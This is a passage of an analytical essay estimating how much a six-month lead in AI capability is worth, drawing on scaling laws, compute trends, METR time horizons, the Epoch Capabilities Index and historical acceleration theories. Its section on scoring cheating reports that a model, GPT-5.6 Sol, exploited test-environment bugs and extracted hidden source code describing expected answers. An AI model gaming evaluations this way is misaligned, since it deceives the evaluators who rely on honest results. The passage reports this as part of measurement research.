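For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Multiplying effective compute by 3.9 would lower the total to 1.94, a fall of less than 2 percent, but small changes in loss can accompany noticeable changes in ability.

According to the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss should be only 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's, but its reducible error should be about 14 percent lower, close to the 13 percent reduction that a six-month lead in training compute alone would give. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an improvement of more than 7 percent over Gopher.

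Ho and colleagues offer a more direct conversion. Their capability score predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and each extra unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. With the average k, a model with 5.5 times the effective compute scores 0.29 units higher, which makes its time horizon 2.9 times as long. With 3.9 times the effective compute, the horizon is 2.3 times as long.

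The 2.9x figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho and colleagues inferred the 6x efficiency gain from the rise in test scores that compute could not explain, so using it to project test scores roughly reproduces the original trend. The 2.2x from compute alone is less circular, but it makes the time horizon only about 1.6 times as long.

Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose a developer makes its model a quarter of the loss-minimising size and trains it on four times as much text. According to the corrected formula, the model would have the same reducible error as a well-balanced model trained with half the compute. Since frontier training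 compute doubles every 5.2 months, this developer would look about five months behind even though it had used just as much compute.

For individual companies, too, more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* concludes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025". Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after OpenAI's GPT-5, had about twice GPT-5's time horizon in METR's tests. This suggests that a company with much less compute could stay near the frontier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead, because Opus 4.5 came out later and METR's estimates have wide uncertainty.

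### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. N and D don't measure reinforcement learning (RL) or inference, the computing needed to run a model. Developers now also use RL, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They can also use more inference by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

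RL provides less information per token than pretraining. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token, while a model in RL may write a whole chain of reasoning before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that ten times as much RL compute improves performance as much as three times as much inference compute.

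If that conversion holds and RL compute grows 5x a year, a follower six months behind could match the leader by letting its model reason about 1.5 times as long. The follower would need this extra compute for every question, which matters a lot to a company serving millions of customers but very little to a government that wants to solve a few hard problems.

Ord also argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that RL mostly improves abilities for which developers can check answers automatically. Benchmark scores are now a weaker guide to other abilities than they were before reasoning models. A lead that comes from RL may therefore be large in programming and mathematics but much smaller in areas such as diplomacy.

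### Can the inputs keep growing?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In February 2026 he thought developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and roughly tenfold again after that. Beyond that point, RL compute can grow only as fast as developers' total compute. Ord suggested that scaling might then matter about half as much as before, though he allowed that new ideas could revive it.

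Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic than Ord, but it mostly addresses whether developers can get more compute, while Ord doubts how much more capable that compute will make AI. Both could be right. The report argues that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use can all continue to grow exponentially until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, as Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* discloses.

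An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined whether power, chips, data or delays in moving information between chips would stop training compute from growing 4x a year. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are likely to be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing. That is 400 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Growing 4x a year from Grok 4, training runs would reach this size in late 2029, or in spring 2029 at the current rate of 5x.

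The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects 3,000 times more training compute by 2030 if growth continues at 5x a year. A run 3,000 times the size of Grok 4's would use 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over seven times the largest run Epoch considered likely to be possible. Data would be a problem well before that point. At 20 tokens per parameter, even a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla.

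Power has to grow quickly too. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year. If that continues, the largest system will need about 16 gigawatts by late 2030. For comparison, all the AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, would draw just over 10 gigawatts before overheads.

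The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a follower that has not started one cannot close the gap in single-site capacity within six months, even with unlimited money.

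Chip supply is already growing more slowly than frontier training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 5x a year while the total grew 2.5x, a 25 percent share would reach 100 percent in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) concluded that continued scaling would require the overall buildout to accelerate. With AI capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch thought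 this would take "dramatic economic changes".

Money for AI compute has not yet run short. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, still too little to meet demand. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

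The present growth rate seems much less likely to last until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is nearly $40 billion a year, and this spending is growing 4x annually. At that rate it would reach $640 billion a year by late 2028 and over $2.5 trillion by late 2029. Other companies could grow faster for a time, but the frontier as a whole probably won't keep growing 5x a year to the end of the decade without a much larger economy or far cheaper chips.

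A slowdown would also reduce what a short lead is worth. If training compute grew 2.5x a year, as chip sales do, a six-month lag would correspond to a 1.6x gap in training compute instead of 2.2x. With efficiency still growing 3x a year, the gap in effective compute would fall from 3.9x to 2.7x, and the leader's advantage in reducible error would fall from 21 to 16 percent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that efficiency gains depend on scale, the advantage would shrink further.

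## Projecting from test results

Forecasters can also ignore compute and extend the trend in test results. But a single benchmark covers only a few years of progress. Models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder test that replaces it cannot be compared with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale that joins easy and hard tests, so one trend line can cover several generations of models.

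### How METR measures a time horizon

METR judges how hard a task is by how long it takes people. Its original collection ranged from snippets of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The larger collection that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in total. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR could not get valid times and used an expert's figure.
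2. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2^(α/β).
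4. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

GPT-4's horizon is 4 minutes, meaning it completes about half of the software tasks that take a person 4 minutes. The method uses release dates only in its last step, so it does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

### How Epoch combines many benchmarks

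The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses no human times. It follows the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model one ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small rise in ability takes a model from failing almost everything to passing almost everything. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

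Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, model A scores 50 percent and model B scores 88 percent, which puts B two units above A. On the hard one, B scores 12 percent and model C scores 50 percent, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common. C would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark, only 10 points more than B, although C's lead over B is as large as B's lead over A.

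METR's method belongs to the same statistical family, but it ties ability to the time humans take to complete tasks. Epoch gave up that link so it could combine many benchmarks. An ECI point therefore has no meaning outside the index, which makes the index harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

The two measures can give different results for the same pair of models. Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original tasks, yet Epoch AI gives both models an ECI of 150. By METR's measure, Opus 4.5 moved the frontier forward by one doubling, or about four months at the recent pace, but by the ECI it didn't move the frontier at all.

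### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. The finding held whether Epoch used every record-setting model or only the main numbered releases from three large developers. For the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

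Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch estimates that the ECI grew by 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. It had previously estimated growth of about 15 points a year since 2024, up from about 8. On the September figures, a six-month lead is worth 7 points at the newer rate and 3 at the older one.

That trend reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. The range covers almost nine months of progress at the current rate.

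Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up, from about 3x a year before 2024 to about 10x a year recently, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At the faster rate, a six-month lead would be worth 3.2x instead of 1.7x. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute, much as Ord argued. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

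There is also some evidence of a second acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth in Epoch's index sped up by the same factor, from 14 points a year, a six-month lead would be worth about 13 points instead of 7.

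Outsiders would have trouble seeing this acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make a lasting speedup more plausible. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the case on trust.

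### What a longer horizon does to success rates

Doubling a model's time horizon raises its chance of success on any one task only modestly. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Those success rates are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds fall by a factor of 4 as tasks get 10.7 times as long, which is 3.42 doublings. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds by 4^(1/3.42), or 1.5, so β in METR's formula is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

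Suppose the leader's horizon is twice the follower's, a lead of about four months. On a task that the follower completes half the time, the leader's odds of success are 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. With a lead of three doublings, or a year, the odds are 1.5³ to 1, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a success rate of 77 percent. The table repeats the calculation for harder and easier tasks.

| Lead | Ratio of horizons | Leader's success where follower has 10% | Where follower has 50% | Where follower has 90% |
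|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2x | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 17% | 65% | 94% |
| 12 months | 8x | 27% | 77% | 97% |

These figures assume that horizons double every four months, that the task resembles METR's, that both models' curves have the same slope as Opus 4.5's, and that METR's formula has the right shape. A common slope is a reasonable assumption, since Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicted unseen results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. The formula fits less well in the flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, where doubling the horizon may barely increase success.

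Small differences in the success rate at each step can compound over a project. Suppose a project has ten steps and a single failure ruins it. A follower that completes each step 90 percent of the time finishes 35 percent of such projects. A leader six months ahead completes each step 94 percent of the time and finishes 54 percent.

The averages also don't show which tasks each model can do. If repeated attempts at the same task were independent, about 60 percent of METR's sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent were. A model therefore tends to succeed at a given task consistently or fail at it consistently, and a follower often can't make up the difference by trying again. If the leader succeeds 60 percent of the time and the follower 50 percent, the leader may reliably do some tasks that the follower always fails. For someone worried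 about cyberattacks, those tasks could matter more than the ten-point difference in average success.

### "5,000 times more capable"

O'Neill and colleagues extend a seven-month doubling time and project that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. The 5,000-fold growth is in the length of the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. For GPT-4, that length was about one minute on METR's original tasks, so a 5,000-fold increase gives 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

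A model that could complete four out of five two-week programming jobs would be very useful. But calling it 5,000 times more capable assumes that a model is twice as capable if it can do tasks twice as long. In METR's formula, the natural measure of ability is α/β, the logarithm of the horizon, which rises by one unit each time the horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian's model scores each AI system's ability without the formula's assumption about task length. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's logarithmic chart almost exactly.

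In O'Neill and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 is 25 times more capable than GPT-4 (4.6 doublings), and the further gain by 2030 is 200-fold (7.6 doublings). The second gain is about 1.6 times the first when measured in doublings, though comparing the multiples would make it seem eight times as large. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI, and the current trend would reach about 212 at the start of 2030, only 1.7 times as high. None of these numbers measures how much more the later system could accomplish.

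The forecast of task length could be too low, since METR's recent doubling times are much shorter than seven months. O'Neill and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. A six-month lead that makes the horizon 2.8 times as long also doesn't make the leader's system 2.8 times as capable.

### Too few long tasks

METR's January collection barely has enough long tasks to measure the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less.

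METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With a four-month doubling time, that interval spans 15 months of progress. Two models tested on the same tasks share some of the error, so the difference between them is more certain than the interval suggests. But a single horizon estimate near the top of the tests' range can't establish a six-month lead.

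ECI scores are more precise. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval still equals about five and a half months of progress.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of engineers. This may not matter much for comparing two models. If the engineers were all 30 percent slower than typical programmers, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the ratios between models' horizons would stay the same. The ratios would be wrong if the engineers were unusually slow only on the long tasks, perhaps because they didn't know the software involved.

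METR's new tasks should help with the shortage, but longer tasks are hard to build and to time. Nguyen and Fithian's warning that the difficulty curve could change shape also applies to them.

### How to score cheating

METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

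METR's standard rule counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress.

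METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from its wider evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The model's ECI score of 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5's, is consistent with this. The standard rule seems best for most purposes, since a user who wants working software gains nothing from a model that cheats on the test. But the rule probably understates what the model could do if it tried to solve those tasks properly, and METR notes that its own prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

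### Clean tests and messy work

Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. Lee points out that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. METR's tasks involve no other agents, they rarely require a model to conserve a limited resource, and few of them penalise a single mistake.

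This objection is strong against reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a programmer for 12 hours, but weaker against comparing two models. If messy work cuts both models' horizons to a tenth, the leader's is still 2.8 times the follower's. The comparison fails if the leader's advantage is mostly in tasks that a program can check, as Ord's argument about reinforcement learning suggests it could be. Epoch gives the same warning about its acceleration study, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics.

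METR has begun to test for this. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, poses a more serious challenge. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds far shorter horizons than METR's trend suggests. More importantly, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly, a six-month lead is worth less than 2.8x on that work. However, the growth data cover only five months at one company, and staff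 may give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Human time and the 50 percent bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks METR's measure is based on a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care METR took over its tasks but objects to measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans and to using 50 percent as the standard of success.

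The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI better for some kinds of task than for others. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is a good predictor across METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite studies that found a weak relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work. A ratio of time horizons is therefore a poor guide to a lead outside software.

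The usual reply about the 50 percent bar is that METR's chart for 80 percent success has shorter horizons but the same exponential shape, as Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out. Witkin, a critic of the chart, agrees that the rate of improvement is similar. METR's formula shows why. At a success rate of q, the horizon is given by

log₂(t) = (α − ln(q/(1 − q)))/β.

If two models have the same β, the difference between the logarithms of their horizons is (α₁ − α₂)/β, which doesn't depend on the success rate q. A leader with twice the follower's horizon at 50 percent success therefore also has twice the follower's horizon at 80 or 99 percent.

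Marcus's objection is much stronger when work must be reliable. If Claude Opus 4.5's curve held at 99 percent success, its horizon would be about seven seconds, although this extends the curve far beyond the two figures used to draw it. Raising success from 80 to 99 percent on a task of fixed length would take about eight doublings of the horizon, or more than two and a half years at four months each. A six-month lead would raise success only from 80 to 88 percent. A company that needs 99 percent reliability may find that neither the leader nor the follower can do the work.

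### Saturation and contamination

When the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the ECI can compensate by adding harder ones, as long as enough models are tested on both the old and new benchmarks. But if the leader scores near the maximum on every available benchmark, the follower will still seem closer than it is.

If test questions end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Marcus notes that METR keeps most of its problems unpublished to prevent this. In an index of many benchmarks, one leaked test has little effect on the overall score, but a developer that trains its models for many popular tests at once could raise its overall score without a matching gain in general ability. If followers do this more than the leader, the gap in scores will understate the leader's advantage on unfamiliar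 tasks.

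## Accelerating returns and the historical growth curves behind them

The trends in compute and test results go back a few years, or at most a few decades. Some forecasters see them as part of a much longer trend. They argue that technology, or the world economy, has been speeding up throughout history and that AI will continue the acceleration. If they are right, a lead of a fixed number of months will become more and more valuable.

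### Kurzweil's law

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who claims in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that progress speeds up because people use the results of one stage to create the next. He gives the example of computers in a shorter statement of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design them on workstations that work out many of the details. Better technology also attracts more money for further development, which adds to the acceleration.

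Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve, but he expects a new method to take over whenever an old one levels off, so overall growth stays exponential. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling exactly once a decade gives a little under 15,000 years, but he also thinks the doubling time is shrinking.

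He turned the idea into a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, so

dW/dt = aW,

where a is a constant. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, N, and supposes that the total amount of computing, N × V, drives the growth of knowledge. If N grows as e^(nt), the solution is

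W = W₀ × exp[(a/n)(e^(nt) − 1)].

This is a **double exponential**, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The curve Kurzweil fits to his data is a true double exponential, although the exponent in the solution printed in the essay rises only with the square of time. The result depends on *a* staying constant, which means discoveries must not get harder as knowledge accumulates.

A double exponential keeps accelerating but, unlike a hyperbola, never reaches infinity. Kurzweil expects this growth to lead to what he calls the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he thinks that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that the word refers to a black hole's event horizon, which outsiders have trouble seeing past, not to a point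 of infinity.

### A century of cheaper computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars could buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

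He fitted this formula to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The table shows the doubling times it implies and how much more computing a dollar buys on current machines than on machines six months older.

| Year | Doubling time | Value of a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 4.1 years | 1.09x |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 1.17x |
| 2000 | 1.2 years | 1.33x |
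| 2045 | 0.7 years | 1.64x |

A fixed lag gains value slowly under steady acceleration. Even in 2045, the gain would be far smaller than near the end of a hyperbolic growth curve.

For 2026 the formula gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months, while Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is 1.7 years. The comparison is rough, because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume a cheaper type of calculation suited to neural networks. Still, 1.7 years is longer than the one year he reported in 2001, although the formula predicts that doubling times shorten. Computing per dollar is still growing exponentially, but its growth rate seems to have stopped increasing.

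### Milestones and who picks them

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the argument to the whole history of life. He plots major events by how long ago they happened and how long until the next one, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points lie close to a straight line. It took two billion years to get from the origin of life to cells, and fourteen years to get from the personal computer to the World Wide Web.

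If the time from each event to the next is always the same fraction of how long ago the event happened, events become infinitely frequent at the present. The chart therefore suggests a hyperbola rather than the double exponential that Kurzweil found for computers. Korotayev reanalysed the series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* and found a curve that goes to infinity around 2029.

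The chart would slope this way even without any acceleration in history. If an event happened a million years ago, the next one on the chart must have come within a million years of it, because it has already happened. This keeps every point on or below a diagonal line. People also remember the recent past in more detail, so they list the telephone and the computer separately but may cover a hundred million years of evolution with one entry.

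Kurzweil answers the charge of hand-picking by saying that fifteen different lists show the same trend, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. However, most of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who doesn't trust them enough to draw that conclusion. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) reports that two of his fourteen lists were not independent of the rest. Modis had supplied the dates for one himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth list is Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

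Even fifteen independent lists would share the bias towards recent events, because modern writers compiled them all. The chart is therefore weak evidence for acceleration and almost no evidence about when it will peak.

Modis has tried to test the trend with later events. An exponential fitted to his milestones implied new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while a logistic curve put the next in about 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update some twenty years after his original forecast, he finds none of the three that the exponential implied. But he decides what counts as a milestone, and someone who included deep learning or the smartphone would reach a different conclusion.

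### Does the series of S-curves have a ceiling?

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth follows S-curves. In his view, the small curves of successive technologies add up to a large S-curve with its own ceiling, whereas Kurzweil expects the total to keep growing. Kurzweil accepts an ultimate limit, set by how much intelligence matter and energy can support, but he doesn't expect civilisation to approach it this century.

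Modis also tries to estimate how much growth remains. Kurzweil thinks many trends are near the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. An exponential has no knee, because changing the vertical scale of a chart moves the point where the curve seems to take off. Modis therefore defines the knee as the time when a trend starts to affect society seriously. For American oil production, world population and Moore's law, he puts the knee at 7 to 13 percent of the eventual ceiling, which leaves room for at most fourteenfold growth after that point.

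That estimate is fragile. In 2006 he allowed for almost hundredfold growth, but he had to assume a ceiling for Moore's law because nobody had observed one. His S-curve for internet use had far too low a ceiling, as did the COVID-19 forecast that Sandberg and colleagues cite. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years, before a possible second wave much later. About two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

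Modis is probably right that no technology grows exponentially forever. But estimating what a six-month lead is worth requires knowing whether growth is close to its ceiling, and his method doesn't establish that.

### The hyperbola in world population and output

A separate argument for acceleration uses estimates of world population and output. If a larger economy supports more people, and more people have more ideas, then growth raises its own rate. The simplest equation for this is

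dY/dt = k × Y^(1 + B),

where Y is output or population, k is a constant and B measures the strength of the feedback. When B is 0, growth is exponential. For any positive B, Y becomes infinite after

1/(k × B × Y₀^B)

years, where Y₀ is the starting level. With B = 1, this is the hyperbola on which a fixed lag is worth more and more as the final date approaches.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday*. Their formula was

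population = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − year)^0.99,

which goes to infinity in November 2026. For thirty years it did well. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, slightly fewer than there were. But for 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the actual number.

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, everyone can use the invention, and better technology allows the population to grow. He also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, as his model predicts. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia, and then Tasmania.

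Kremer's comparison supports the idea that a larger starting base can turn into a growing lead, but only among societies that cannot learn from each other. AI developers are far less isolated than Tasmania was, since they hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use each other's products.

The pattern ended around 1960. Population growth peaked in that decade at about 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent, because people had fewer children as they got richer. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has grown by closer to 3 percent a year since. More output no longer leads to more people, which was one part of the feedback.

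In the Coefficient Giving study *Modeling the human trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a version of the equation with random shocks to output since 10,000 BC. His median date for infinite output was 2047, which he takes as a sign that the economy can be unstable, not as a literal forecast. With random shocks, a hyperbolic trend can include a few slow decades, but sixty years of slower growth with a known cause look more like a change in the process than bad luck. The best reply is that AI could restore the feedback if a richer world can buy more machines that do research, even though it no longer has more children as it gets richer.

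### Jumps between growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the economy has gone through long periods of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the last. He estimated that output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every fifteen years or less in the industrial era. He thought that if another jump of similar size came, output might double every two weeks or faster.

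On this view, the value of a lead depends on how fast the economy is doubling. A six-month lag amounts to a factor of only 1.02 when the doubling time is fifteen years, but about 8,000, or thirteen doublings, when it is two weeks. A lead would therefore be worth little until the jump and then an enormous amount to whoever made it first, provided the others couldn't quickly join in. But Hanson's history contains only two such jumps, a very small sample for predicting the size of a third.

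The ancient data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. There are no national accounts from ancient economies, so researchers usually multiply a rough population estimate by an income close to subsistence. The resulting output figures mostly reflect guesses about population. The data points are also few and often centuries apart.

These doubts are more about the shape of the curve than about whether growth sped up. An economy growing by 3 percent a year gets seven trillion times larger in a thousand years, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. A forecaster can be confident that growth sped up without knowing whether the next acceleration will come in five years or five hundred.

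### Discoveries that get harder

The software entrepreneur Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the assumption that knowledge speeds up its own growth in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories as they learn more about a natural system. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, unlike new generations of chips. They thought that software with human-level intelligence would require a deep understanding of the brain, so the brake would delay it well past Kurzweil's date.

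Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. One of those arguments is that the human genome project finished on time because the tools kept improving. In 1990, scientists had just spent a year reading a ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptics expected the job to take a century or more. The example is a good answer to anyone who assumes that tools will stay the same, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves. The genome has a known length, so scientists could tell how much they had left to read, while nobody knows how much remains to be understood about the brain.

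AI has since advanced in a way that depends less on understanding the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Developers of language models have taken the third, training large networks on text without a detailed theory of how people think. The complexity brake may still apply to neuroscience, but it has not slowed AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

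If AI progress did slow beyond some level of capability, the leader would slow first. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and the follower at 94, each gaining a point a month, and that progress is half as fast above 100. Six months later the leader is at 103 and the follower at 100. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in points has halved from six to three.

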